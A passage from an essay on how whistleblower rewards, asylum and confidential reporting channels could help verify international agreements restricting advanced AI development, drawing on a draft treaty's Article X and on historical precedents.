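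That assumption makes the estimate look optimistic. An office that accepts tips could open within a year, but a channel that can withstand a determined security service is much harder to build. Scher and Thiergart also rate interviews with AI staff as quick to introduce, and expect both methods to be critical if states need an agreement soon.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower programs as one of six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, and whistleblowers could also expose attempts to defeat the technical layers, such as tampering with the chips.

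Hundreds of people usually work on a large AI model. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each decided independently whether to report a violation, the secret would probably come out. But a government can divide the work so that few people understand the whole, and choose those few for their loyalty. Baker and colleagues think it is unclear whether money, asylum or moral appeals would overcome a serious effort to do this.

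Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go furthest and write out a full treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs, monitor smaller ones and restrict some research. Article X promises "protections, incentives, and assistance" to people who in good faith give credible information to the coalition or to any member state. Its main terms are:

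- It covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers, and also relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk.
- Member states must prevent retaliation, including dismissal, criminal cases, imprisonment and violence. Contracts that forbid such reports are void.
- A government that mistreats an informant breaks the agreement and may face sanctions or further restrictions on its AI work.
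- The coalition's technical body and the member states must run confidential channels and protect informants' identities.
- Member states must offer informants and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, travel documents and safe passage.

The article also covers reports of any activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction, even if it breaks no other rule.

Article X uses the word "incentives" but sets no payment. Scher and colleagues cite it elsewhere in their commentary when they mention financial incentives for whistleblowers, but their notes on the article treat payment as an optional change that might look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

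Asylum has firmer precedents. A 1949 law let the United States admit up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues note that the 1951 Refugee Convention might need a supplement to cover AI informants. They also point out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not protect informants from their own governments.

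### Who would pay without a fine

The money for rewards has to be available before anyone reports a violation. Treaty members could pay annual contributions into a common fund, since a reward from a rival government, like those the United States offers through Rewards for Justice, would make the informant look like a spy. An independent panel should decide on payments, because the accused state would be one of the contributors and could otherwise use its vote to delay them.

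Deposits from member states would be closer to the SEC model. Each state could place $1 billion with a bank in a neutral country, so that it could not withhold the money if accused of a violation. If inspectors confirmed an informant's report, the informant could receive 4% of the violator's deposit, or $40 million. A $1 billion deposit would do little to deter a government that expected superintelligence to make it dominant, but it would be enough to pay the engineer in the first example.

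A flat payment would invite fraud. The draft agreement bans groups of more than 16 top-end AI chips outside monitored sites, and 16 cost only about $500,000 in 2025. Two people could assemble 17 chips in a basement, have a friend report them and share $40 million. The payment should depend on the size of the violation, and the panel should refuse to pay anyone who staged it.

The fund must also pay in a form the informant can use. A large transfer to an informant still living under the accused government would identify her. The panel could hold the money until she leaves, or use it to support relatives who are already abroad.

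### How inspectors could test a claim

Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when somebody independently confirms the claim, which is much easier for some violations than for others.

| Alleged violation | Who may know | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret data center | Builders, suppliers, security and finance staff | Counting chips, and measuring power supply and cooling |
| Forbidden training run at a known data center | Engineers and the staff who manage the chips | Repeating declared computations and checking power records |
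| Forbidden research by a small team | A few researchers | Interviews and documents |

The draft agreement provides for challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites at another state's request. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A government could erase files in that time, but it would struggle to remove thousands of chips. Inspections would therefore be better at detecting hidden hardware than research that needs only ordinary computers.

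An inspection also needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Article X makes no exception for the accused, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council votes to stop it. Even so, no state requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, so a better voting rule would not by itself ensure that anyone acts on a tip.

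Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation. If refusal also counted as confirmation for a reward, a government could not deny an informant the reward by blocking an inspection. But people could then profit from false claims about military bases, which governments would refuse to open whether or not they had anything to hide. Paying only part of the reward after a refusal would reduce the incentive to make false claims.

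The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If a country's sites attracted 200 tips a year and inspectors could not tell good ones from bad, a true tip would have a one-in-ten chance of leading to an inspection. Even with the safe channel, the engineer would then need more than $10 million instead of $4 million. A cheating government could also use up the year's inspections by sending false tips about its own innocent sites.

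### False accusations and espionage

A false report that a state has broken a treaty can do far more harm than a fine does to a company. In 1999 an Iraqi engineer sought asylum in Germany, where he told the intelligence service that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States presented his story to the UN Security Council in February 2003, weeks before it invaded Iraq. In 2011 he admitted that he had made it up. The draft agreement would allow states with "credible evidence" of a forbidden AI project to sabotage or even bomb it as a last resort, so a false report that seemed credible could help start a war.

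Withholding the reward until inspectors confirm the claim removes only the financial motive to lie. Asylum is also a motive, and it can't wait for confirmation, because an honest informant might face prison at home if the evidence disappeared. The host country could offer temporary protection during the investigation, then permanent residence to people who reasonably believed what they reported, even if inspectors found nothing. It could prosecute those who knowingly lied, as economists who favor large rewards recommend.

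The accused state will fear that rivals will use the channel to steal technology. Baker and colleagues would let the parties agree in advance what informants may disclose. An employee could describe a violation in general terms and say where to look, but could not hand over models, data or code. The parties would also agree on the questions inspectors may ask, so that staff could tell their government if inspectors pressed for trade secrets.

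The proposed reporting procedure is also meant to defeat surveillance. The accused country would have to send relevant employees on regular visits of equal length to a building that the inspectors control, so a visit would not mark anyone as an informant. Inspectors could check publications and social media to see whether the right people had come, and impostors could also reveal the deception. Each employee could read her project's official declarations on a supervised computer and tell inspectors if they did not match what she knew.

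The draft agreement is weaker in this respect. Its technical body must protect informants' identities but must also pass all the information it receives to the United States and China. A Chinese researcher's report would therefore reach Beijing, and if it contained details known to only eight people, it could identify her even without her name. She could report directly to the American government, because the article protects reports to any member state. That might be safer for her, but it is the kind of report her own government would find hardest to distinguish from spying.

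### When a government runs the project

The same problems arise inside a single country if its government develops advanced AI itself. The False Claims Act would not help an engineer who reports that an agency skipped a safety test, because the agency has not defrauded the government. Under the 1955 law, the president must approve larger rewards. That makes sense for a tip about a smuggled Soviet bomb, but it would let a president block a reward for a tip about a project the president ordered.

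The accused may also control the reporting channel. American intelligence staff can take urgent complaints to an inspector general, who can pass them on to Congress through the agency's head. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks after consulting the Justice Department.

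A democracy can make the reward money somewhat independent of the project that informants report on. Congress could give informants a legal right to a fixed reward once auditors with security clearances from outside the project confirmed a serious danger. If the government refused to pay, a court could order payment from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation for court awards against the United States, without another vote in Congress. The government could still ask the court to exclude secret evidence, which might end the case. Informants would depend on judges and auditors who could resist the executive, which authoritarian states lack.

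In such a state, only an outside authority could make a credible promise. If the government has signed an agreement, its staff may meet foreign inspectors on routine visits. If it has not, an informant's main option may be a foreign intelligence service, and going to one would expose her to a charge of treason.

A very large project can keep most of its staff from knowing enough to report it. More than 100,000 people worked on the American atomic bomb, and most did not know what they were building. Yet several who did know, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed secrets to the Soviet Union, mainly out of conviction. An AI project might need far fewer people, especially once AI systems do much of the engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train such systems to report violations and refuse to help with them. A government could have that training removed, but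 whoever removed it could become an informant.
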